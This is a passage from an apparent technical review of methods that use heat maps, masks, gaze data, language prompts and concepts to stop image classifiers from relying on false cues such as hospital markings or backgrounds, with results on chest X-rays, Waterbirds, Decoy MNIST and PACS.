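Medical images often contain false cues because researchers have to combine datasets. The largest open collection of tuberculosis X-rays, for example, contains no healthy patients, so the healthy X-rays must come from another source. Each hospital has its own markings and ways of positioning patients, so a network can tell the classes apart by recognising the hospital. In one earlier study, a network identified the source of an X-ray even after researchers had removed the lungs from the image.

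Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, address this with ISNet, a training method that penalises a classifier for using anything outside the lungs. It does not use Grad-CAM. Its heat maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from a class score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, back to the pixels. If input $a_j$ contributes $w_{jk}a_j$ to output $z_k$, it receives that share of the output's relevance $R_k$:

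$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}\,a_j}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the division stable. If the lungs contribute 3 to a score of 2 and a letter at the edge of the X-ray contributes −1, the lungs receive a relevance of about 3 and the letter about −1.

ISNet's background loss takes the absolute values of the map, divides them by the average relevance inside the lungs, and penalises what remains outside. Because of the division, the network cannot reduce the loss just by shrinking the whole map. The loss covers the maps of all classes. Otherwise, a network could learn that a letter L over the shoulder counts against "normal", which would make "tuberculosis" more likely while leaving the map for tuberculosis clean. A second term keeps the relevance inside the lungs from vanishing or growing without limit. The total is

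$$\mathcal{L} = (1-P)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + P\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LRP}}$$

with $P$ between 0 and 1. The trained network has the same structure and speed as an ordinary classifier.

For COVID-19, Bassi and colleagues trained on a mixed dataset of 13,932 X-rays and tested on 3,180 from other hospitals and cities. The three classes were normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. For tuberculosis, they combined patients from the TB Portals collection with healthy people from CheXpert, a large American dataset, and again tested on X-rays from elsewhere. The confidence intervals imply that the tuberculosis test set had several hundred images.

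The table includes ordinary training and all but one of the lung-mask methods they compared. Macro F1 combines precision (the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it) with recall (the share of a class's images that the network finds) and averages the result over the classes.

| Method | COVID-19, macro F1 | COVID-19, AUC | Tuberculosis, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (DenseNet-121) | 0.546 | 0.808 | 0.576 |
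| Cut out the lungs, then classify | 0.645 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| GAIN (trains Grad-CAM maps) | 0.466 | 0.724 | 0.676 |
| RRR (penalises input gradients) | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.728 |
| ISNet | 0.773 | 0.952 | 0.809 |

ISNet's lead is large in both tests. In the COVID-19 test, all of its additional correct answers were for patients with other pneumonia. Of these 1,295 patients, the ordinary network recognised 381 and labelled 608 as COVID-19, while ISNet recognised 1,210 and labelled four as COVID-19. The two networks were almost equal on normal X-rays, with 211 and 210 out of 370 correct. ISNet found fewer of the 1,515 COVID-19 patients, 1,266 against 1,390, so a hospital whose priority was to avoid missing cases might still prefer the ordinary network. ISNet's F1 was still higher for both the normal and COVID-19 classes, because it wrongly gave those labels to far fewer X-rays.

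In tuberculosis detection, ISNet had a macro F1 of 0.974 on X-rays from the training sources, and ordinary training scored above 0.985. On X-rays from outside sources, ISNet scored 0.738 and ordinary training 0.566. ISNet was thus about one point worse on familiar data and 17 points better on new data, as one would expect if the accuracy it lost had come from a false cue. These datasets are an extreme case, however, because the hospital an X-ray comes from is almost enough to predict the diagnosis. When all classes come from the same hospitals, relying on the background improves ordinary training's accuracy less, so ISNet has less to correct.

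GAIN did worse than ordinary training on COVID-19, even though it used the same lung masks to train Grad-CAM maps. Bassi and colleagues argue that such training can produce maps with a clean background while the background still influences the prediction. This can happen because each position in the last layer draws on a wide area of the image. A marking on the shoulder can affect a position over the lungs, and the Grad-CAM map then shows its influence as coming from the lungs. LRP traces the prediction back to the pixels, which makes the background's influence harder to hide.

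Removing everything outside the lungs before classification leaves no background for the classifier to use, but it worked less well than ISNet. Bassi and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained on such images may learn to use the outline of the lungs. If so, part of ISNet's advantage comes from something other than ignoring the background. Viviano and colleagues test this kind of question directly in chest X-ray experiments, which a later section discusses.

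### Training on what radiologists looked at

Lungs are easy to outline, but most of the lung area in an X-ray may be irrelevant to the diagnosis. Eye tracking can record where a specialist looked. *GazeRIB* (Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) used eye-tracking recordings of five radiologists and three residents who had each read the same 80 chest X-rays up to nine times over about three months. For every reading, the researchers blacked out the parts of the image the reader had not looked at. They trained a network on these partly black images, then froze its features and trained a new last layer on complete X-rays.

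The task was to grade lung disease from normal to severe. Kittisut and colleagues compared each network trained with gaze data to one trained without it, using seven architectures and ten random starts. They tested the networks on 2,897 X-rays from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Gaze data from all eight readers raised macro F1 by 7.5 points. Data from the three residents alone raised it by 5.9 points, and data from the five radiologists alone by 5.4. A single reader's data raised it by 1.9 points on average, which was not statistically significant.

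They then tested the same networks, without retraining, on two outside datasets with simpler labels. On 6,054 studies from the SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA COVID-19 collection, annotations from every group of readers improved AUC, by 1.9 to 4.2 points. On 1,938 images from MIMIC-Eye, no group's annotations made a significant difference, and those from single readers lowered AUC by 1.4 points. At Emory, the annotations had raised AUC by 4.1 to 5.9 points, so only part of the benefit carried over to the COVID-19 collection and almost none to MIMIC-Eye.

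The advantage of using several readers may come from having more training data rather than from differences in how the readers look at images. Each reader contributed about 700 partly black images, and all eight together contributed 5,685. Kittisut and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these two explanations. The benefit also varied by type of network. With all eight readers, four of the convolutional networks gained 10.4 to 14.8 F1 points, while one transformer hardly changed and the other got worse.

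### Guidance that stays with the original data

In *DALE-CT* (2026), a study of chest CT scans, the version of the model with the strictest additional training targets performed best on the original dataset. On outside scans, after the classifier was retrained, it scored below versions with lighter targets or none. The best version without additional targets reached an AUC of 0.757. The paper suggests that very specific targets can tie a model to the data they came from. However, this ranking is based on point estimates, and the intervals for two of the better-performing models, with AUCs of 0.755 and 0.748, overlap.

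Three other medical studies from 2026 compare guided and unguided training in more familiar conditions. In *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), guidance improved the match between Grad-CAM maps and annotated regions on chest radiographs for all four networks, but its effect on classification was mixed. Once guidance was on, making it stronger changed the classification score by only 0.02 to 0.04. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) also reports that guidance made the maps fit the experts' boxes better, with validation accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

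Guidance made more difference when labelled images were scarce. *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026) studies networks learning three classes from one, three or five examples of each. On chest X-rays, the guided network reached 73% in some configurations, while the unguided one never exceeded 56.21%. With so few examples, many features separate the classes by chance, and an expert's outline rules out most of them. Boyd and colleagues' training set was also small, which may be one reason their marks helped.

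### What the annotations cost

The annotations in these studies differ greatly in how much human work they need:

| Study | Annotation | Source | Annotated training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zunino and colleagues | Object outlines | People, for the COCO dataset | About 25,000 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Regions of object parts | GPT-3.5 and Stable Diffusion | All source images |
| Boyd and colleagues | Marks that supported a correct decision | 363 online workers | 1,821 |
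| Bassi and colleagues | Lung outlines | A segmentation network from an earlier study | 13,932 |
| Kittisut and colleagues | Eye movements | Five radiologists and three residents | 80 |

More human annotation does not consistently bring larger accuracy gains. TIDE and ISNet made two of the largest improvements using automatic annotations. Bassi and colleagues think hand-drawn lung outlines might improve ISNet further, but it outperformed the other methods without them. Automatic outlines are only available when software can already find the relevant object, as it can with lungs, dogs or faces. Such software may not exist for a rare lesion, and the experts who could mark it are expensive.

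Boyd and colleagues collected 10,750 annotations, nearly six per usable image, from people with no special training. Kittisut and colleagues used only 80 X-rays but relied on 5,685 usable readings by specialists. The recordings came from an earlier study, so they cost nothing extra, but a new hospital repeating the procedure would have to pay for new ones. It might need fewer than eight readers, since three achieved about three quarters of the gain.

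Automatic annotations replace some of the human effort with computation. ISNet computes one heat map per class for every training image, so training takes longer as the number of classes grows. This is manageable for two or three diagnoses, but the 65 classes of Office-Home would require 65 maps per image.

More annotation would not help against a false cue inside the marked region, such as the colour of the digits in Colored MNIST. If one hospital's scanner produces darker images, the lungs are darker too, and a network can identify the hospital without using anything outside them. To handle differences in colour, contrast or style, a method needs something besides annotation, such as TIDE's altered copies.

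## Theory and experiments with a known false cue

When researchers plant a false cue in the training data, they know how well it predicts the label in both the training and test data, so they can measure whether a training method makes a classifier stop using the cue. A small calculation shows what such a method can gain and when it does harm.

### A true feature and a false cue

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from horses using two features. The animal's shape indicates the right class in 85% of images in every domain. The background indicates the right class in 95% of training images but only 10% of images from the new domain. Both classes are equally common, and within each class the two features' errors are independent.

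Let $t$ be 1 if the shape points to "cow" and −1 if it points to "horse", and let $c$ do the same for the background. The best classifier for the training data weights each feature by its log-odds of being right:

$$s = \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\,t + \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,c = 1.73\,t + 2.94\,c$$

The classifier predicts "cow" if $s$ is positive. When the two features disagree, the background determines the prediction because 2.94 is more than 1.73. The prediction therefore always matches the background, and accuracy falls from 95% in training to 10% in the new domain. With a penalty that removes the background's weight, the classifier is 85% accurate in both domains.

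If training refits the shape's weight each time the penalty gets stronger, the penalty only has to reduce the background's weight below about 1.29 to change the answers. Accuracy stays at 95% on the source data and 10% on the target until the weight crosses that threshold, then becomes 85% on both. A researcher who watches only source accuracy would see no effect and then a ten-point loss, and would choose not to use the penalty.

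RSC and DivCAM hide whatever the prediction relies on most, whether or not it is a false cue. The table shows what happens if training hides the stronger feature in every image. The second row swaps the two training rates, but the background still agrees with the label in only 10% of target images.

| Agreement with the label in training | Ordinary training: source, target | Stronger feature hidden: source, target |
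|---|---|---|
| Shape 85%, background 95% | 95%, 10% | 85%, 85% |
| Shape 95%, background 85% | 95%, 95% | 85%, 10% |

Hiding the stronger feature gains 75 points on the target in one case and loses 85 in the other. Both training sets contain one feature that predicts the label correctly 95% of the time and another that does so 85% of the time, so the two cases can't be distinguished from this data alone. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as an annotation or a second domain.

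RSC and DivCAM hide features in only some of the images. In this example, partial hiding has no effect, because the best weight for the shape is 1.73 whether or not the background is visible, and the images that still show the background keep its weight at 2.94. Partial hiding can help a real network, which has to learn its features as well as their weights and may learn the shape poorly if the background already predicts almost every label.

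### Penalising gradients outside the permitted region

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, supply the missing information as a mask. For each training image $n$, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if input $d$ (a pixel, for instance) should not matter and 0 otherwise. Their loss, which later papers call RRR, penalises the network if a small change to a forbidden input would change its output:

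$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

Here $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large network weights $\theta_i$.

In the cow example, the mask would mark the background as forbidden. For an image in which both features indicate "cow", the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.991. The derivative with respect to the background is 2.94 × (1 − 2 × 0.991) = −2.89, so this image adds (−2.89)² = 8.35 to the penalty before it is multiplied by $\lambda_1$. The shape adds nothing, however large its weight, because the mask does not mark it as forbidden.

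Ross and colleagues penalise large gradients in forbidden regions instead of rewarding them in the right ones, because gradients on relevant inputs should often be small when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

Their main image test is Decoy MNIST, in which each handwritten digit has a grey patch of four by four pixels in a randomly chosen corner. In training, the shade of the patch is 255 − 25$y$ for digit $y$, so it reveals the label. In testing, the shade is random. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. On ordinary MNIST, the same network scored 98% in training and 96% in testing. With the penalty on the patches, test accuracy on Decoy MNIST returned to the level for ordinary MNIST.

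In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues made tiny colour images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about three pixels at the top. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. Using masks to forbid the corners in about 1,000 images, 5% of the dataset, made it use the other rule. Fifty masked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

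Ross and colleagues also tried a method without masks. They trained a network, marked the inputs with its largest gradients as forbidden, and trained a new one, repeating this several times. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored normal accuracy, but in some cases the last networks used the patches again. Ross and colleagues suggest showing all the networks to an expert, who would choose the one with the best reasons. They do not claim that the procedure itself finds the right network. This is consistent with the cow example, in which the training data were not enough to make the choice.

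They also warn against choosing $\lambda_1$ by validation accuracy when the validation images contain the same false cue. They recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the classification loss and the penalty are about equal. In their tests, this range gave the highest test accuracy, while a much stronger penalty reduced the network to guessing.

### When the cue is a colour

A mask of forbidden pixels cannot describe a false cue that lies on the object. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalise groups of inputs instead. Their method, CDEP, uses contextual decomposition, which splits each class score into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen group of inputs $S$ and a remainder. The user gives a target $e$ for that part, and the loss adds the difference:

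$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\sum_i\sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S}\big\rVert_1$$

For a false cue, the target contribution is zero. The network computes $\beta$ in the same forward pass as its prediction, so training, unlike with RRR, does not need the gradient of a gradient. However, each type of layer needs its own decomposition rule. Erion, Janizek and colleagues point out in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) that this requirement may rule out some networks, such as those based on attention. Their method, expected gradients, does not need such rules.

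Rieger and colleagues tested all three methods on ColorMNIST, in which each of the ten digits has its own colour during training and the test set inverts the colours. It differs from DomainBed's Colored MNIST, which has two classes and noisy labels. A single pixel can show a colour but not a shape, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels, which leaves the network free to use groups. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over thirty runs:

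| Test | Ordinary training | CDEP | RRR | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.2 | 31.0 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 97.8 |

All three methods almost solve Decoy MNIST, where the patch is separate from the digit. On ColorMNIST, guessing would score 10%, and only CDEP does better, at 31%. Expected gradients reaches 10% only when the penalty is so strong that the network gives the same answer for every image. CDEP still gets most digits wrong, although converting the images to grey would solve the problem. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge this and present the task as a toy example.

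Rieger and colleagues also tested CDEP on a false cue that was already in the data. In a public collection of skin images, about half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones do. An automatic rule found the patches by their difference in colour from skin, and CDEP penalised their contribution to the prediction. On test images without patches, the AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89 and F1 from 0.56 to 0.61. Simply leaving the images with patches out of the training set achieved much of this gain, with an AUC of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.59. RRR lowered the AUC to 0.75, but because of memory limits they had to use small batches and could not search widely for its best settings.

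This test probably understates the danger of the patches. A network that treats them as a sign of a benign lesion would do the most harm on a malignant lesion with a patch, and the dataset contains no such image.

### Waterbirds and guidance from language

The most common test with photographs is Waterbirds, in which a classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The images show birds cut out of their original pictures and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the usual version, about 95% of the training birds are on the matching background, with 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, which is usually that for waterbirds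 on land. In a harder version, Waterbirds-100, every training bird is on the matching background.

Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, replace the human mask with a sentence. They give CLIP the prompts "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird". Grad-CAM then shows which regions of each training image raise its similarity to these prompts. With $A_i$ as the resulting map, scaled from 0 to 1, their method GALS adds a softer version of the RRR penalty to the classification loss:

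$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,(1-A_i)\right|$$

The penalty is strongest where CLIP finds no bird. CLIP only has to locate the bird, and the classifier learns to tell the two kinds of bird apart. This is useful because CLIP alone reached a worst-group accuracy of only 43.5%.

GALS raised worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to 76.5% on the usual version of Waterbirds and from 34.3% to 56.7% on Waterbirds-100. With prompts about landscapes instead of birds, the same training images produced a better background classifier, raising worst-group accuracy from 72.9% to 80.2%. The prompt can therefore at least partly determine which of two perfectly correlated features the network learns.

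Ordinary training on the usual version, in which 240 of the 4,795 images show a bird on the wrong background, reached 73.1%, whereas GALS reached 56.7% when trained on the version with no such images. A few counterexamples seem to have helped more than guiding the network on every image.

Petryk and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on validation images with the same balance of backgrounds as the test set, and reused those settings for Waterbirds-100. In DomainBed's terms, this is close to oracle validation. They tuned the ordinary network in the same way, but GALS also had a penalty weight to adjust.

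In their measurements, better heat maps often accompanied better accuracy, but not always. On Waterbirds-100, a network with an attention mechanism but no guidance had a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training (41.6% against 34.3%), but its heat map peaked on the bird in fewer images (26.0% against 46.5%). GALS improved both measures, raising worst-group accuracy to 56.7% and the share of images with the peak on the bird to 59.3%.

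The method fails when CLIP cannot find the object. It also requires the false cue and the true feature to occupy different pixels. Petryk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses race as a false cue when estimating a person's age, where no map could separate the cue from the features that indicate age.

### MaskTune: hiding what a trained network uses

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) trains a network normally, then computes a Grad-CAM-style map for the network's predicted class on every training image. It blacks out the pixels where the map is more than two standard deviations above its mean and trains for one more epoch on the masked images at a low learning rate. It uses no human-made masks or prompts. Like RSC and DivCAM, MaskTune hides the strongest evidence, but it does so after ordinary training and in all images.

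The first test of MaskTune used digits sorted into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. A small blue square marked 99% of the training images in the low class and 1% in the high class. In the biased test set, only the high digits had the square. MaskTune reached 98.3% accuracy on this set, while masking randomly chosen windows reached 59.1%. The activation map evidently located the square more reliably than random selection.

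This test suits the method. Fine-tuning with the square hidden does not directly lower the square's weight, but it can raise the weight of the digit's shape until it exceeds the square's. This should work best when the true feature predicts the label about as well as the false cue, as a digit's shape does. In the cow example, the shape is too weak to outweigh the background this way.

Another weakness was that one pass of masking was not enough when there were two planted squares. Accuracy on the biased test set was only 24.7% after the first pass, presumably because the network switched from one square to the other. A second pass raised accuracy to 97.0% if it kept the earlier masks, but only to 30.7% if it did not. A user who does not know how many false cues there are will not know how many passes to make. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest stopping when the network can no longer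 fit the masked training images.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues corrected Waterbirds before using it, because some backgrounds already contained other birds and some landbirds had the wrong label. On the corrected data, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, and MaskTune raised this to 86.4%. Group DRO, which uses the background labels to give the worst group more weight in training, reached 89.3%. The original Waterbirds paper reported 60% for ordinary training, and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues attribute the whole rise to their corrections. However, Petryk and colleagues got 73.1% on the uncorrected images, so part of the rise probably comes from differences in training. The choice of data and training settings can change worst-group accuracy by more than the 5.6 points gained with MaskTune.

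MaskTune can also reduce reliance on a cue that nobody could outline in an image. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, blond men make up only 0.85% of the training images, and networks use signs of gender to predict hair colour. MaskTune reached 78.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with a published 47.2% for ordinary training, but its average accuracy was lower, at 91.3% compared with 95.6%. On ImageNet, where nobody had planted a cue, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 78.2%. As in the cow example, a network that uses a feature less also loses the correct answers that feature supplied, so both losses are to be expected.

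### Which loss, and how many annotations

The studies above use different networks, heat maps and losses, so their gains do not show which choice matters. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared four losses under the same conditions, using rectangles around the objects instead of exact outlines. Rectangles are easier to draw but always include some background.

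The difference between two of the losses shows why this matters. Let $M$ be 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside, let $A^+$ be the positive part of the heat map, and let $\hat{A}^+$ be the same map divided by its largest value. The $L_1$ loss compares the map with the rectangle position by position, while the Energy loss considers only the share of the map that falls inside:

$$\mathcal{L}_{L_1} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\big|M_{hw}-\hat{A}^+_{hw}\big|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Energy}} = -\frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}A^+_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w}A^+_{hw}}$$

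Suppose an image has four positions, with a rectangle around the first two and a bird that fills only the first. A map that highlights just the bird, (1, 0, 0, 0), has an Energy loss of −1, the lowest possible. Its $L_1$ loss is 0.25, which would fall to zero if the map also highlighted the grass in the second position. The $L_1$ loss therefore rewards the network for using background inside the rectangle.

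The experiments support this. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the rectangles by up to 50%, the maps from the $L_1$ loss got steadily worse, while those from the Energy loss were almost unaffected. On PASCAL VOC, drawing rectangles on only 25 images, 1% of the training set, raised the share of the heat map inside the objects' rectangles by up to 23 points and lowered the F1 score by 0.3 points.

On Waterbirds-100, they again used rectangles on only 1% of the images. The Energy loss raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1%, and the $L_1$ loss raised it to 51.1%. The backgrounds of their validation images matched the birds, as in training, so validation accuracy could not reveal which settings worked on the mismatched birds. The table collects the Waterbirds results:

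| Study and version | Guidance | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, with method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petryk and colleagues, 95% matching | CLIP maps for all images | 73.1 | 76.5 |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, corrected | None (MaskTune) | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| Petryk and colleagues, 100% matching | CLIP maps for all images | 34.3 | 56.7 |
| Rao and colleagues, 100% matching | Rectangles on 1%, Energy loss | 43.4 | 56.1 |
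| Rao and colleagues, 100% matching | Rectangles on 1%, $L_1$ loss | 43.4 | 51.1 |

The two best results on Waterbirds-100 are almost equal, although one method used about a hundred times as many maps as the other. The networks and baselines differ, so this is only a rough comparison. Both results are also far from a solution, because guessing would get half of the waterbirds on land right and the guided networks do only about six percentage points better.

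### Concepts and prototypes that a person can remove

Networks with interpretable parts allow a more direct correction, because a person can find the part that responds to the false cue. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts, such as the shape of the bill or the colour of the wings, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) built the TravelingBirds dataset to test whether this makes a network less dependent on backgrounds. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, appear on forest paths in training but in coffee shops in testing. The concept models were more accurate than standard ones on the changed backgrounds.

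Koh and colleagues attribute the result to species sharing concepts. If each species has its own background and ten species have a curved bill, a network can identify the cuckoo from the forest path, but only one of the ten species with curved bills appears on forest paths. To predict "curved bill" from the background, the network would have to learn all ten backgrounds, so learning the bill may be easier.

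A network trained on concept labels can still rely on the background. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) describes how researchers usually prepare the concept labels of CUB, the bird dataset behind these tests. They reduce 312 attributes to 112 concepts and take a majority vote within each species, so every image of a species has the same labels, even when the bill is not visible. If the background identifies the species, a network could therefore predict all 112 concepts from the background without any training error. Koh and colleagues stress that robustness depends on the choice of concepts.

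In a more recent Waterbirds experiment, *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) compares a linear concept model with a new variant, HCBM, when both have concepts for birds and backgrounds. Retraining with only the bird concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 6 to 10 points for HCBM and about 13 points for the linear model. Overall accuracy also rose by 2 to 4 points.

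Deleting the background concepts from the trained HCBM without retraining had a very different effect, raising accuracy by 39.7 points for landbirds over water but lowering it by 23.2 points for waterbirds on land and 53.2 points for waterbirds on water. These changes are consistent with the model now predicting "landbird" too often, because much of its evidence for "waterbird" had been water. In the cow example, deleting the background's weight was enough because the shape already had its best weight. Real concepts overlap, so their weights depend on one another, and the model has to relearn them after a concept is deleted.

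Prototype networks allow a similar correction. Bontempelli and colleagues (2022) observe in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* that a false cue can affect ProtoPNet's output only if some prototype responds to it. Their method, ProtoPDebug, shows a person each prototype with training images that match it strongly. The person clicks on matches that look wrong, and ProtoPDebug cuts out that part of the image as an example of what the prototypes should not match. These steps repeat over several rounds.

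One click on a prototype can replace masks on many images. With two classes and ten prototypes per class, a person has 20 prototypes to check, regardless of the number of images. A person can also catch a grass prototype tied only to cows, which ProtoPNet's automatic pruning misses. However, the picture of a prototype can mislead, as Grad-CAM maps can. A prototype that seems to show a cow's head may also respond to the grass around it, and the person would approve it by mistake.

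### What the theory adds

Several of these papers include mathematical arguments. The cow example is useful for checking their assumptions because the best classifier is known in both domains.

Huang and colleagues' bound for RSC assumes that one classifier is best in every domain. In the cow example, the best weight for the background is 2.94 in training but $\ln(0.10/0.90) = -2.20$ in the new domain, where the background usually indicates the wrong class. The assumption therefore fails in the situation that a method against false cues should handle. It could hold if the feature extractor had already removed the background, but the bound would then apply only after the main problem had been solved.

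For MaskTune, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues prove that masking produces a model at least as complex as the original. They assume that training always finds the least complex model that fits the data, and that both models fit the original training images. The result follows almost immediately, because if the masked model were simpler, ordinary training would have found it instead. This supports the idea that masking pushes a network beyond its simplest solution, but it doesn't show that any added complexity comes from the true feature.

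*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee et al., 2023) analyses how many annotated examples a network needs to also satisfy a constraint on images without annotations. The analysis uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. For linear models with weights of limited size, this complexity is at most $B/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of examples and $B$ reflects the limit on the weights, so quadrupling the number of examples halves the bound. The examples need explanation annotations but no class labels.

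A linear model is an easy case for gradient constraints because its gradient is the same for every image, so a model that does not use the background in one image does not use it in any. A deep network's gradient varies between images, and a network that satisfies the constraint on the annotated images may not satisfy it on the rest. Bounds of this kind also apply only to new images from the same distribution, not to a new domain, and they assume that the annotation marks the right feature.

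Even a constraint that holds on every training image can fail to remove a false cue. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, argue that methods based on local explanations work only if training also makes the network very smooth, which lowers its performance. The cow example shows how this can happen. Replace the background's contribution of $2.94\,c$ with the curve

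$$2.94\,\tanh(5c)$$

At $c = 1$, this contributes 2.94 to the log-odds of "cow", and at $c = -1$ it contributes −2.94, almost exactly as before. But the curve is nearly flat at both points, with a slope of 0.003 instead of 2.94. A gradient penalty on the training images is therefore close to zero, although the classifier still relies on the background. The curve is steep only between the two values, where there are no training images and the slope reaches almost 15.

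Strong smoothing would prevent such a steep curve, but it would also restrict how the network uses the shape. Heo and colleagues propose changing the irrelevant features directly and training the network to keep its answer. In the example, this means switching the background from pasture to stable while keeping the cow the same, which changes the log-odds by 5.9 and exposes the problem. They report that this outperforms earlier methods and that combining it with one of them works best.

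Their argument shows only that gradient penalties can fail. On Decoy MNIST, the penalty removed almost all of the patches' effect. Perturbation needs the same information as RRR, since someone has to specify which part of the image may change. But training on altered images may make better use of that information than training on an explanation.

### Knowing the cue in advance

Most of these experiments rely on methods that use knowledge of the cue. Ross and colleagues knew which corner held the grey patch. Rieger and colleagues wrote a rule to find coloured patches on skin, and in ColorMNIST they penalised single pixels because they knew the cue was a colour. Petryk and colleagues needed only the word "bird", but they tested the method on a dataset whose cue lies in the background. MaskTune needs no description of the cue, but the two-square test shows that the right number of passes depends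 on how many cues there are. In a new dataset, somebody first has to notice the cue, and the next section examines how well heat maps help people do so.

The experimenter also decides how badly the cue will fail. In the cow example, a classifier that ignores the background is 85% accurate in any domain, while one that follows it is accurate only as often as the background matches the label. Ignoring the background therefore helps only if it matches the label in fewer than 85% of images. If it still matched in 90% of the new images, a penalty that made the classifier ignore it would lower accuracy by five points. Rao and colleagues saw a similar trade-off on PASCAL VOC and COCO, where training and test images are alike. Better-placed heat maps generally came with somewhat lower F1 scores, because an object's surroundings were still useful evidence in the test images. Waterbirds lowers the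 cue's agreement with the label from 95% or more to 50%, and ColorMNIST lowers it to zero. At a new camera site or hospital, nobody knows how often the cue will match the label until they have labelled some of the new images.

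## Control experiments: is the explanation what helps?

Guided training might raise accuracy on an unseen domain for reasons other than directing the network to the right regions. Hiding features adds noise, penalising heat maps constrains the network, and each new method has settings that its designers can tune. If these effects explain the whole gain, the map itself contributes nothing, and a map of the wrong region would help about as much.

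Researchers can test whether the explanation is what helps by replacing it with something uninformative and keeping the rest of the method. If the method hides features, the control is a random mask of the same size. If it uses human annotations, the control is deliberately wrong annotations, such as an outline of empty pasture instead of the cow. To rule out tuning as the cause of any improvement, researchers also need to give ordinary training as many trials as the new method and use the same rule for choosing among them.

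Some studies in the earlier sections included such controls, and the content of the map mattered. MaskTune's activation maps worked much better than random windows when the false cue was a blue square added to the images. When Petryk and colleagues prompted CLIP with landscapes instead of birds, the network became better at recognising backgrounds. In both cases the experimenters knew that the false cue occupied its own part of the image, but nobody knows whether this is true of ordinary benchmarks.

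### How to match a random mask

A random mask usually disturbs the class score less than a targeted mask of the same size. In the small DivCAM example, the four positions contributed 2, 0, −0.25 and 0.5 to a class score of 2.25. Hiding the position with the highest map value lowers the score by 2, whereas hiding one position at random lowers it by 2.25 / 4 = 0.56 on average. A random mask would have to cover 89% of the positions to lower the score by 2 on average.

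If the targeted mask works better, it may do so because it covers the right evidence or only because it makes the task harder. A stricter control would use the mask of another image from the same class, which keeps the size, shape and typical position of a targeted mask. It would also adjust the amount of masking until both versions raise the training loss equally.

### Random and targeted hiding in RSC

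Huang and colleagues compared several ways of hiding evidence on PACS, all with ResNet-18. Cutout hides random patches of the input image, and DropBlock hides contiguous blocks of the feature maps. AdversarialDropout chooses what to hide so that the network's output moves as far as possible from the correct label. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| What training hides | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Photo | Average |
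|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.96 | 73.93 | 70.59 | 96.28 | 79.94 |
| Random image patches (Cutout) | 79.63 | 75.35 | 71.56 | 95.87 | 80.60 |
| Random features | 79.55 | 75.56 | 74.39 | 95.36 | 81.22 |
| Blocks of features (DropBlock) | 80.25 | 77.54 | 76.42 | 95.64 | 82.46 |
| Strongest activations | 81.03 | 77.86 | 76.65 | 96.11 | 82.91 |
| AdversarialDropout | 82.35 | 78.23 | 75.86 | 96.12 | 83.07 |
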